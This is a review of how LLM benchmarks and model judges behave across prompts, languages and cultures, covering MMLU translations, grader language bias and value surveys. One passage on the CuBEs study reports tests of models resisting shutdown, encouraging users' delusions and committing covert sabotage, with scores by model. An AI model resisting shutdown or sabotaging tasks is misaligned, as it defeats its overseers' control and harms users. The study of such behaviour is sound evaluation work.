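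An earlier version of JudgeSense, withdrawn after review, contained an error that made good judges look inconsistent. Most factuality prompts asked whether a statement was correct, so the right reply to a true statement was "yes". One prompt asked whether the response contained factual errors, so the right reply to a true statement was "no". When that prompt was paired with one of the others, the software compared the two replies directly and recorded a disagreement. On such a pair, a perfect judge would have scored 0 for consistency, while a judge that always said "yes" would have scored 1.

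The mistake showed up because the apparent rate of changed verdicts was nearly the same for every judge, when real instability should vary from one judge to another. In the current version, both prompts in each pair use the same answers with the same meaning. Software could instead translate the answers before comparing them, but Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that this would partly test whether the judge understands negation, which is a different skill.

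### Using a judge in place of answer extraction

When Hua and colleagues replaced option probabilities with a judge that had the answer key, the variation between templates on ARC-Challenge almost disappeared. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this kind of judging on 600 much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges received the question, the correct answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and setting them to reason less made no difference.

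That figure is probably a little high. For 553 of the 600 answers, the study treated the verdict that at least 90% of the judging set-ups gave as correct, so it could not detect mistakes that nearly all of them shared.

Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. The study defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and switching to another judge could change it by up to 56.1 points. If a judge makes errors on a share e of the answers and has leniency L, it raises the tested model's score by

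e × (2L − 1)

When 3.5% of the answers have errors, the short prompt adds 2.2 points to the score and the long one adds 0.2. A 56.1-point change in leniency would move the score by about 4 points, which is far less than bad extraction rules can move it but more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

A model judge can remove the instability that answer extraction adds to scores, but it can also introduce its own. The evidence that it removes instability comes from tests where the judge marks short answers right or wrong against a key. The new instability is clearest when the judge rates quality on a scale, answers a vague question such as whether a reply is interesting, or decides without a key which of two difficult solutions is correct.

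Rankings can behave differently from individual verdicts. Subasic and colleagues had a judge mark four models under five wordings of its instructions and compared the resulting rankings:

| Task | Mean Kendall's tau between wordings |
|---|---|
| Overall quality of replies in everyday dialogue | 1.00 |
| Quality of replies in topical conversation | 0.83 |
| Overall quality of replies in dialogue with a persona | 0.80 |
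| Quality of summaries | 0.64 |
| Correctness of answers about a text (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 |

Ratings of overall quality had one of the lowest kappas, but the ranking on everyday dialogue never changed, probably because the judge became stricter or more generous with all four models at once. The ranking on SQuAD was the least stable, even though the judge had a reference answer. Subasic and colleagues conclude that wording affects objective tasks more. A simpler explanation is that all four models answer most SQuAD questions correctly, so tiny changes reorder the models. The judge also rated answers from 1 to 5, which allows more disagreement than a verdict of right or wrong.

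Using a judge also doesn't remove the need for answer extraction, because software still has to read the judge's verdict. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked a Claude Sonnet model which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant, it refused about 25% of the requests and gave unreadable output for another 22%. Yang and colleagues had two judges debate, and their software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict. The software didn't record how often this happened, so some of the improvement they measured after the debate may have come from the software reading the later verdicts correctly.

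## Cultural knowledge in the questions

Better prompts, answer extraction and judges don't change what the questions are about. Culture gets into benchmark questions in at least four ways:

- Some questions require facts about one country. An accounting question in MMLU asks when a seller implicitly guarantees that goods suit the buyer's purpose under the UCC, the commercial code of the US states.
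- Others use local names, foods or units as a backdrop. In one GSM8K problem, Lisa and Peter sell chocolate bars door to door, and the model has to work out how many are in a box.
- Translation changes the language but keeps the assumptions. In the Yoruba version of MMLU, a history question still quotes Thomas Jefferson and asks what contributed to the US Constitution.
- An answer key can be right in one place and wrong in another. If a question in Spanish asks for the minimum voting age, the answer is 18 in Spain and 16 in Argentina.

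A model can answer incorrectly even when it has the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that misses the voting-age question may know both countries' laws but have guessed wrong about which country the question was about.

### How much of MMLU depends on culture

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review the English originals of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators reviewed each question and marked whether answering correctly required cultural knowledge (such as religious customs), geographic knowledge (such as a region's laws or landmarks) or knowledge of a dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators applied the same tag, and as culturally agnostic otherwise.

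The annotators labelled 792 questions (28%) as sensitive. Of those tagged with a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those tagged with a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture. About three-quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

The 28% figure comes from a sample that gives every subject equal weight, but MMLU has many more questions on some subjects than on others, so the share in the full test could be different. The guidelines also defined cultural or regional knowledge broadly, including Hume's idea of practical reason, logical fallacies, and miles and gallons. A question about Hume has the same answer everywhere, so "sensitive" here doesn't necessarily mean that the answer varies from place to place.

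The two kinds of question also cover very different subjects:

| Subject area | Sensitive questions | Agnostic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 442 (56%) | 208 (10%) |
| Social sciences | 208 (26%) | 392 (19%) |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 23 (3%) | 927 (45%) |
| Medicine, business and other | 119 (15%) | 531 (26%) |

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on each subset and compared the results with the ranking on all 2,850 questions. On the agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the sensitive questions. They conclude that translated MMLU distorts rankings.

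The agnostic subset has an advantage in this comparison because it makes up 72% of the set it is compared with. It is also more than twice as large as the sensitive subset, so chance affects its scores less. Even the larger shifts are modest. If the models move 7.3 places in total, about four to seven of the 91 pairs have swapped order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.84 to 0.92.

The scores are harder to interpret than the ranks. Large open models averaged 66.8% on the culturally sensitive questions and 61.6% on the agnostic ones, probably because the agnostic subset contains nearly all the science questions. In Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, the sensitive questions were harder. Using the same number of each kind can't by itself change which average is higher, so the direction of the gap must depend on which questions, languages and models the comparison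 includes.

### Newer models on the same questions

Frontier models now do well on Global MMLU in every major language researchers have tried. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten of these models on 250 culturally sensitive and 250 culturally agnostic questions. It reports averages from 89.2% in English down to 84.5% in Turkish, but doesn't separate the two kinds of question.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared rankings of 29 open models on the two kinds in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings were nearly identical, with a tau of 0.91 to 0.94, so only 12 to 18 of the 406 pairs of models changed order. But the models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and rankings are less likely to change when the gaps between models are so wide.

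Training may change the gap between scores on culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive questions. In *The Art of Asking* (2025), a model trained on translated prompts scored 67.7% on agnostic questions and 60.5% on sensitive ones, a gap of about 7 points. A version trained on culturally adapted prompts scored 70.0% and 67.0%, a gap of 3 points. With 200 questions of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the narrowing could easily be chance.

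The prompt effects described earlier may also be stronger on sensitive questions. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, turned Global MMLU Lite into speech and varied the speaker's accent and gender and the order of the options. Option order had the largest effect on the gap in answer stability between sensitive and agnostic questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers varied more on sensitive questions (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on agnostic ones (0.28).

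### Telling bad translations from missing knowledge

A translation error can make any question harder or unanswerable, even one about algebra. Cultural content stays in the question however good the translation is.

Translation errors are common, but they seem to affect models' scores more than their ranks. Reviewers for Global MMLU edited 37% of the machine-translated questions they checked, although some edits only improved the style. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, compared human and machine translations of the same questions. Every model scored lower on average with the machine translations, but the two model rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They differed by three swaps between neighbouring models that were statistically tied.

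Better translation doesn't always raise scores. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on machine translations of culturally sensitive questions into Yoruba than on human translations. They suggest that the models learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text.

A study can separate the effect of language from that of cultural content by including questions with no cultural content as a control. If translation lowers scores on mathematics and on local customs by the same amount, the language is the cause. If scores on local customs fall further, something other than language must explain the extra drop.

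Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, built a benchmark that allows this comparison. It has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school exams, professional certificates and licence tests. The prompt names the country each question comes from, which avoids the voting-age problem. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English and sorted them into four kinds. Averaging the published scores of the four proprietary models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7) gives these percentages:

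| What the answer depends on | Example | Original language | English translation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing regional | Mathematics | 77.2 | 75.2 | 2.0 |
| Rules that differ between countries | Speed limits | 73.7 | 68.4 | 5.3 |
| Well-documented facts about a place | Major wars | 83.8 | 81.7 | 2.1 |
| Knowledge found mainly in local sources | Folk customs | 69.3 | 60.8 | 8.5 |

These models are unlikely to be worse at mathematics in English, so the 2-point loss in the top row probably comes from faulty translations. Scores on well-documented facts fall by no more than that, but scores on local knowledge fall by 6.5 points more. Either the models recall local facts better in the local language, or GPT-5.5 mistranslates the names of dishes and rituals more often than equations. Testing the models on expert human translations of the same questions would show which explanation is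 right.

In the original-language column, the models score 14.5 points lower on questions that rely on local sources than on questions about well-documented facts. Neither set is translated, so translation can't explain the gap. Questions about a place aren't hard in themselves, since the well-documented ones have the highest scores in the table. The label "culturally sensitive" covers both kinds of question.

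The labels are a weak point because GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, labeled which facts were well documented in English. Two people who sorted 100 of the questions matched its labels about 80% of the time.

For weaker models, language is the main obstacle. Of the region-specific questions that Llama-3.1-8B got right in English, it got 57.5% wrong in the original language. The figure was 54.2% for questions without regional content, so only about 3 points of the loss are specific to regional knowledge.

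In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) translated over 750 questions about 29 regions into five languages and found that the accuracy of Qwen3-14B depended strongly on the language (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). As a control, they added different random strings to the questions, which produced no such variation (p = 0.80). This rules out ordinary prompt sensitivity as the cause, but bad translations or the model's weak Swahili could still explain the result, because they didn't translate any culture-free questions for comparison.

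### Translated tests and locally written ones

Instead of translating MMLU, researchers can collect questions in places where people speak the language. KMMLU does this for Korean and CMMLU for Chinese. BLEnD has questions about everyday life, such as food, sport and family, in 16 countries.

Thellmann and colleagues compared machine-translated MMLU with six locally written sources, giving seven pairs of tests. Agreement between the model rankings depended on how much the tests' content overlapped. Tau reached 0.89 for tests based on school and university subjects but fell to 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. At 0.51, about 100 of the 406 pairs of models swapped order.

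They also tested whether the translated score helps explain scores on the local tests beyond a model's size and its reading ability in the language. Four of the seven pairs showed a robust benefit and two a marginal one. For Skolprov, which draws on Sweden's university entrance and medical licensing exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores (95% interval 3.8 to 25.3), but it added nothing significant for SwedishFacts (p = 0.24). SwedishFacts is the only local test without answer options, so its format may explain part of the difference.

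Scores on a good Swedish translation of MMLU are therefore quite informative about how models will do on Swedish exams, but much less so about how well they know Sweden.

Locally written benchmarks can also agree better with users than translated ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared benchmark scores with people's judgements of the models. The correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, which was written in Chinese, and 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU into Chinese. But translated versions of ARC and GSM8K reached 0.70 to 0.85 across languages, so local authorship evidently isn't necessary for agreement with users. It may matter most when the original questions are full of facts about another country.

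Local tests also show gaps in models that score high on MMLU. On the hard version of *CulturalBench* (2024), which covers 45 regions, people scored 92.4%, while the leading models of the time scored between 28.7% and 61.5%. Models often failed questions with several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. Access to a search engine can narrow such gaps. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), it raised a Gemini model's score on BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%.

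The best model overall isn't always the best in each language, but the evidence for this is limited. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score, and other models beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of those. In Oromo, the small Gemma 3-4B scored highest, with 27% against Gemini's 23%, but both scores are close to what guessing would produce.

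Locally written questions can also have wrong answer keys. On about a third of the local-fact questions from Ghana, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either language. The paper attributes this to missing knowledge, but on nearly half of these questions the models did significantly worse than chance, which suggests a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key rather than missing knowledge alone.

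### The same sum in another country

Mathematics problems offer a cleaner test, because the setting can change while the correct answer stays the same. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) adapted 1,198 GSM8K problems to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. GPT-4o identified names, foods, places and other cultural details, and a script replaced them with entries from a hand-made dictionary for each country. The problems stayed in English and kept the same numbers. Each of fourteen models tried every problem three times and got credit for it only if all three answers were right.

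The models generally did worse on the adapted problems, with drops from 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The study checked significance with McNemar's test. If b answers change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test divides b − c by √(b + c), the same standard deviation as in the comparison of templates. A ratio above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A 5.9-point drop means that b exceeds c by about 71 problems, which would be significant even if 300 results had changed. Claude's 0.3-point drop is a difference of about four problems. Several models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed significant drops for most countries, while Claude and Mistral Saba mostly didn't.

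Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, adapted all 1,319 GSM8K test problems to India, China, Japan, Korea and a mixed African setting. They tested six open models with five prompts, again using McNemar's test. Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 13 points on the African version and 8.7 on the Japanese one, and many of its drops were significant. Gemma 3-27B scored up to 1.3 points higher on three of the five versions than on the original.

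Both studies show that these changes can affect scores, but it's less clear that culture is the reason. Neither includes a control that swaps details for others from the same culture, such as replacing Lisa and Peter with Karen and Steve, and the chocolate bars with cookies. This control matters because GSM8K has been public since 2021, and models that have partly memorised it might do worse after any substitution.

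Some of the substitutions also damaged the problems. In the Pakistani version of the chocolate problem, two people sell sai bhaji door to door, and the question is how many sai bhaji are in a box. Sai bhaji is a dish of spinach and lentils, which isn't normally counted in pieces. Elsewhere, the script replaced "wife" with *jija*, which means a sister's husband, and Karim and colleagues count the resulting mistakes as misunderstandings of family relationships. Changing the currency but not the numbers also produces amounts that people rarely use, such as 0.1 Haitian gourde.

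An example from Tomar and colleagues looks suspicious too. Jim watches television for two hours and reads for half as long, three times a week, and the question is how many hours this takes in four weeks. Mixtral correctly answered 36 for Jim. For Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin and Ken, it answered 12, which leaves out "three times a week". Five names are unlikely to cause the same mistake. All five versions came from one template, and 12 would be correct if the template had lost that phrase.

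The evidence that familiarity helps is even weaker. Karim and colleagues say that Mistral Saba, which was trained on data from the Middle East and South Asia, handled the Pakistani problems better than some larger models, but they also list Pakistan among the countries where its score dropped noticeably.

### What a "general" score should include

Singh and colleagues argue that MMLU's Western content makes it a poor global benchmark. A developer can raise a Yoruba-language model's score on translated MMLU by teaching it American law, but not by teaching it Nigerian law.

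The opposing argument is that cultural knowledge is legitimate to test because users need it. EPFL's *Beyond translation* quotes Angelika Romanou saying that models "need to know cultural and regional nuances". On this view, a question about the US Constitution is fine, but calling the total score "general ability" is a mistake. Romanou worked on both Global MMLU and INCLUDE, so these positions are compatible, and the main issue is what to do with the culturally specific questions.

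One option is to delete the culturally sensitive questions. *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, removed everything that GPT-4o flagged, although human experts flagged far fewer items. Deletion also changes the mix of subjects. In the annotated MMLU sample, the share of humanities questions would fall from 23% to 10%, and the share of science, technology and mathematics questions would rise from 33% to 45%. The remaining test would be fairer across countries but no more general.

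Adding questions from more countries has its own problems. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that about one question in 37 in one benchmark asks when a Colombian municipality was founded, and traced these questions to a single contributor. The questions make the test look more global without showing whether a model knows much about Colombia. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) similarly criticises cultural tests that rely on encyclopedia facts or stereotypes.

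Singh and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for the two kinds of question. If C is the score on sensitive questions, A the score on agnostic ones and w the share of sensitive questions, the overall score is

S = wC + (1 − w)A

Suppose model X gets 80% on agnostic questions and 70% on sensitive ones, while model Y gets 78% and 76%. X leads overall only if fewer than a quarter of the questions are sensitive. At MMLU's 28%, Y leads by 0.2 points. Readers can see from the subscores, but not from the total, that the order depends on the mix of questions. If one model leads on both kinds of question, the mix can't change the order, so the dispute doesn't affect the choice between those two models.

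Small subsets limit how often this comparison works. With 200 questions of each kind and accuracy around 80%, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The labels also add uncertainty. When Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label questions from Global MMLU Lite, it marked as culturally sensitive only 62% of the questions that human annotators had.

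Separate scores also don't resolve whose culture a benchmark should cover. MMLU's sensitive subscore mostly measures knowledge of the United States and Europe, along with general aptitude for the humanities. A high subscore could mislead a company choosing a model for customers in Ghana. The company would learn more from a score on questions that Ghanaians wrote and checked.

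## Language and culture in grading and in tests of values

Even if Ghanaians write and check every question, a human or automated grader may still mark the same answer differently in another language. Culture matters even more in tests of behaviour, social bias and values, which usually have no answer key. An apparent difference between countries in such a test may come from the model, the grader or the wording of the test.

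### The same answers in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders treat languages equally. They used pairs of answers to the same instruction, one better than the other, with the same content in 23 languages. Eight open evaluators scored each answer separately. Four were prompted judges that gave marks from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which output a score and mostly serve to train other models.

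All eight evaluators gave significantly different average scores to different languages. The prompted judges' averages varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

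The usual check on a grader misses this. Evaluators often report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Suppose a score is q + b, where q depends on the answer and b is a bonus for the language. Two answers in the same language get the same bonus, so the difference between their scores is

(q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂

If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer in one language, the bonus cancels out when two answers in that language are compared, so pairwise accuracy can be perfect however large the bonus is. But the bonus can change which answers pass a fixed threshold. On safety questions, one reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same threshold. One answer, which accepted the premise of a loaded question about why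 free speech leads to hate speech, scored −4.5 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.6 and passed.

A bonus like this distorts a comparison between one model's Hindi and English scores, but it doesn't change the ranking of models that all answer in the same languages, as long as each model gets the same bonus.

Subtracting each language's average bonus narrowed the gap in pass rates by 60.9% on average. Some of the gap remains because the spread of scores also differs between languages and some items get a larger bonus than others. The correction also relies on language-identification software, which can fail when a text mixes two languages. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, though neither is a current frontier model.

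The cause is unclear. Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators score more generously when they are less certain. Their main measure of uncertainty adds up how surprising each token is to the model. The average surprise per token barely differs between languages, so the total mostly reflects the number of tokens in the text, and a preference for more tokens could produce the same correlation. But other measures of uncertainty showed a similar pattern, so their explanation remains plausible.

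### Rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tested whether a judge ranks models the same way in three related languages. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, using the same settings for details such as the industry and the problem. GPT-5-mini graded 100 conversations per model in each language. The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were fairly stable. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report a Kendall's tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges need calibrating in each language before anyone uses them to assess coherence.

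But the average coherence scores in the same paper tell a different story:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The models rank in almost the same order in all three languages. Only the top two and the bottom two change places, and tau calculated from these averages is 0.80 to 0.87. The near-zero figures may come from an error or a different calculation, so they are weak evidence that the judge failed.

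The rankings changed a lot on another measure, how well the judge could work out the settings behind a conversation. GPT-4.1-mini came first in Estonian and joint fourth in Finnish. However, the models wrote new conversations in each language, so GPT-4.1-mini may really have followed its instructions better in Estonian. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the content the same.

Bad wording can also make a grader look biased. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mixture of Hindi and English whether GPT-4o-mini penalises correct answers that begin with a phrase like "I think". In a pilot with five questions, the model accepted 95% of the confident correct answers and only 60% of the hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik then found that some of their Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates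 and expanded the test to 320 questions, the model accepted more than 99.8% of both the confident and the hedged answers.

The pilot had only 20 correct answers of each kind, so the original gap came from seven answers. Because the templates and the number of questions changed together, it isn't clear how much each contributed. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, still favored confident answers, but only in direct comparisons. Given two correct answers, it chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases.

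### Behaviour tests set in different countries

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a conversation is set in a particular country. They looked at six behaviours, including political bias, implicit stereotyping, resisting shutdown and encouraging a user's delusions. One model wrote the scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash played the user and scored how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10. They tested 13 models in English, using scenarios set in 12 countries and a baseline with no specified country.

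Ayad and colleagues report that the baseline misstated the average across countries in 15 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour. The largest gap was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on political bias, where it scored 8.8 in the baseline but averaged 2.7 across the 12 countries. Kimi K2 had a gap in the other direction on covert sabotage, where it scored 4.7 in the baseline but averaged 8.3 across countries.

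Each baseline score comes from only nine conversations. In the full results, 14 of the 78 gaps have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and chance alone would produce about four. Some of the differences are probably real, but culture may not have caused them. The baseline scenarios on political bias covered topics such as the divide between American conservatives and progressives, while those set in non-Western countries covered religion and colonial history. Models may express stronger opinions on some topics than others, or Gemini may be better at spotting bias in American politics. A second set of baseline scenarios would have shown how much scores change just because the pipeline wrote new scenarios.

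The study also compared model judges with people. Five annotators from each country decided whether an AI in a short dialogue had shown a given behaviour. In one Philippine example, a user blames an illness on *usog*, a folk belief. The AI rejects this explanation but helps the user keep a record for a doctor. The annotators had to decide whether that help validated the belief. The majority answers from the 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 such questions. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority answer 67.7% of the time. Ayad and colleagues conclude that model judges understate real differences between cultures.

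This conclusion is reasonable but not well established. Annotators from the same country often disagreed, with an average weighted kappa of 0.28, so another five people might have produced a different majority. This disagreement adds random differences between countries that a consistent judge wouldn't reproduce, even if it accounted for cultural differences perfectly. The dialogues were also adapted to each country, so German and Pakistani annotators judged different texts.

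### Translated tests of social bias

Researchers often translate an English test of stereotypes and treat a lower score in the new language as a sign of less bias. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) includes a kind of control that CuBEs lacks, measuring how much the score changes when the English items are only reworded. Kumar calls this change the noise floor.

Each item offers two ways to continue a text. In one, a nurse finishes a night shift, and the continuations are the same except that one calls the nurse "she" and the other "he". If p₊ and p₋ are the model's average token probabilities for the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions (as geometric means), the stereotype score is

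p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

Ten open models averaged 0.536 on 362 English items, where 0.5 means no preference. Kumar then machine-translated the items into seven languages. For comparison, software translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English.

| Version | Average change in score | Models with a statistically reliable drop | Same choice as in English |
|---|---|---|---|
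| English, reworded | 0.008 in either direction | 0 of 10 | 70% |
| Spanish | −0.007 | 0 of 10 | 63% |
| French | −0.017 | 1 of 10 | 62% |
| Chinese | −0.019 | 3 of 10 | 58% |
| Arabic | −0.020 | 5 of 10 | 59% |
| Korean | −0.026 | 5 of 10 | 56% |
| Swahili | −0.029 | 6 of 10 | 54% |
| Hindi | −0.030 | 8 of 10 | 57% |

The Spanish drop is no larger than the noise floor, while the Hindi, Swahili and Korean drops clearly exceed it. Most of the noise comes from the limited number of items. The changes in individual scores from rewording have a standard deviation of about 0.20, so the average over 360 items would typically move by 0.008 even if rewording had no consistent effect.

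Even a real drop in the average score doesn't show that a model is less biased in Hindi. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on two items in English, and 0.9 and 0.1 on the same items in Hindi. Its average falls from 0.7 to 0.5, although its preferences have become stronger. Kumar's results look more like this than like a general loss of bias. Across the languages, scores stayed about as far from 0.5 as in English, but an item's English score poorly predicted its translated score. The correlation was 0.23, compared with 0.48 between original and reworded English items.

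Poor translation explains little of this. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 69% of the translations fully faithful, and the drop beyond what rewording caused was 0.018 on those and 0.020 on all of them. Unreliable Hindi scores don't seem to explain it either, because scores on Hindi items correlated at 0.84 with scores on their Hindi rewordings. But those rewordings kept the key words and were often close to the original, so the 0.84 isn't directly comparable with the 0.48 for English.

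Simple software mistakes can also hide real differences. When Kumar put two easily made labelling errors back into the pipeline, the English score fell to 0.49 and none of the drops was reliable.

### Surveys of a model's values

Researchers also use surveys, often the World Values Survey, to estimate which country's values a model's answers most resemble. The survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with over 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). An evaluator gives a model the survey's questions, such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10, and compares its answers with those of each country's respondents.

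The instructions determine what the test measures. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses one prompt that asks for the model's default judgement and another that asks it to answer from the perspective of a given culture, which measures how well it can imitate a group. The analysis uses English for the first prompt and mostly the local language for the second, so a difference between the results could come from either the assigned perspective or the language.

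One way to compare the answers is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale for two distributions to match. If 30% of a model's answers would have to move by one step on a four-point scale, the distance is 0.3, or 0.1 after dividing by the maximum of three steps. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used this measure on models from the US, Poland and China and found that none matched its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was furthest from Chinese respondents, but it was also a much smaller model than the other two.

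Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such results depend on question format. They gave 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for either a number or the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

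That comparison is slightly unfair to the models because a country's answer is an average over many people, while a single model answer can only move in whole steps. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so if a third of the answers move one step in the same direction, the average shifts by 0.11. Still, an evaluator who used only one format could easily mistake its effect for a cultural difference.

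Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. It favoured some countries over others when it had to choose between people from two countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. The result therefore depends on the format, but GPT-4o may still have a preference, since its training may have taught it to choose the neutral answer.

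Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured these effects for 12 models on ten survey questions. They repeated one prompt with ten random seeds and also tried 30 prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_culture is the standard deviation between models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. The exact wording of the question mattered too. Asking about "the role of God" gave a median ratio of 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's own wording, "How important is God".

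The ten questions also place countries and models on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular ones. Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

### Does averaging leave a cultural signal?

The 42% figure describes the noise in one administration of the survey, and averaging over several reduces it. If the errors were independent, averaging over 30 prompts would reduce the median ratio from 0.87 to 0.16 (0.87/√30). But the effects of tone aren't independent, because all the friendly prompts may push a model in the same direction.

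Repeating the same prompt does even less to account for the effect of wording. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) asked models each question 20 times, but always with the same prompt structure. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used 101 questions, 13 pairs of language and country, four models and four kinds of prompt. It recorded 21,008 responses, which works out to exactly one per combination.

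Some broad patterns remain after averaging. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in the self-expression half, including the Chinese ones, as GPT models had been in earlier work. The other two refused to answer too many questions to be placed. The study used only English, so it can't show whether the models would be in the same half in other languages.

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lean without asking about values directly. Six models were given everyday questions about food, family and leisure, each with four equally valid answers from different cultures. The UK and US answers received 35% of the choices, averaged over four orders of the options and adjusted for how often each culture appeared. Equal treatment of the 12 cultures would have produced 17%. This is good evidence of a default that doesn't depend on option order. But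 when a question is in English and gives no location, a model might reasonably infer that the user is British or American, so the default needn't reflect the model's values.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small open models and found that letting models explain their answers can bring their average answers closer to people's. When Mistral wrote out its reasoning and was sampled randomly many times, the mean squared difference between its answers and Americans' was 0.022, similar to the difference between some Western countries. The difference was 0.188 when Mistral still wrote out its reasoning but always took the most likely token, so free-text answers help only in some set-ups.

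Libovický also checked whether models' answers to different questions correlate with each other as people's do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. The distance between human populations in these correlation patterns ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between Mistral and Americans was 1.62. Part of this gap may be noise from the limited number of model runs. Even so, a close match on average answers isn't enough to show that a model shares Americans' values.

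The defence therefore supports broad claims, such as that models tend to lean Western when asked in English, but not yet precise claims about which country a particular model resembles.

### Separating culture from wording and grading

A controlled experiment can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Several wordings with the same language and setting | Effect of wording |
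| The same answers, graded in two languages | Effect of the grader |
| Several wordings set in each of two cultures, in one language | Effect of the cultural setting, plus any grader bias about that setting |
| Several faithful translations of the same items | Effect of language, plus any grader bias about that language |

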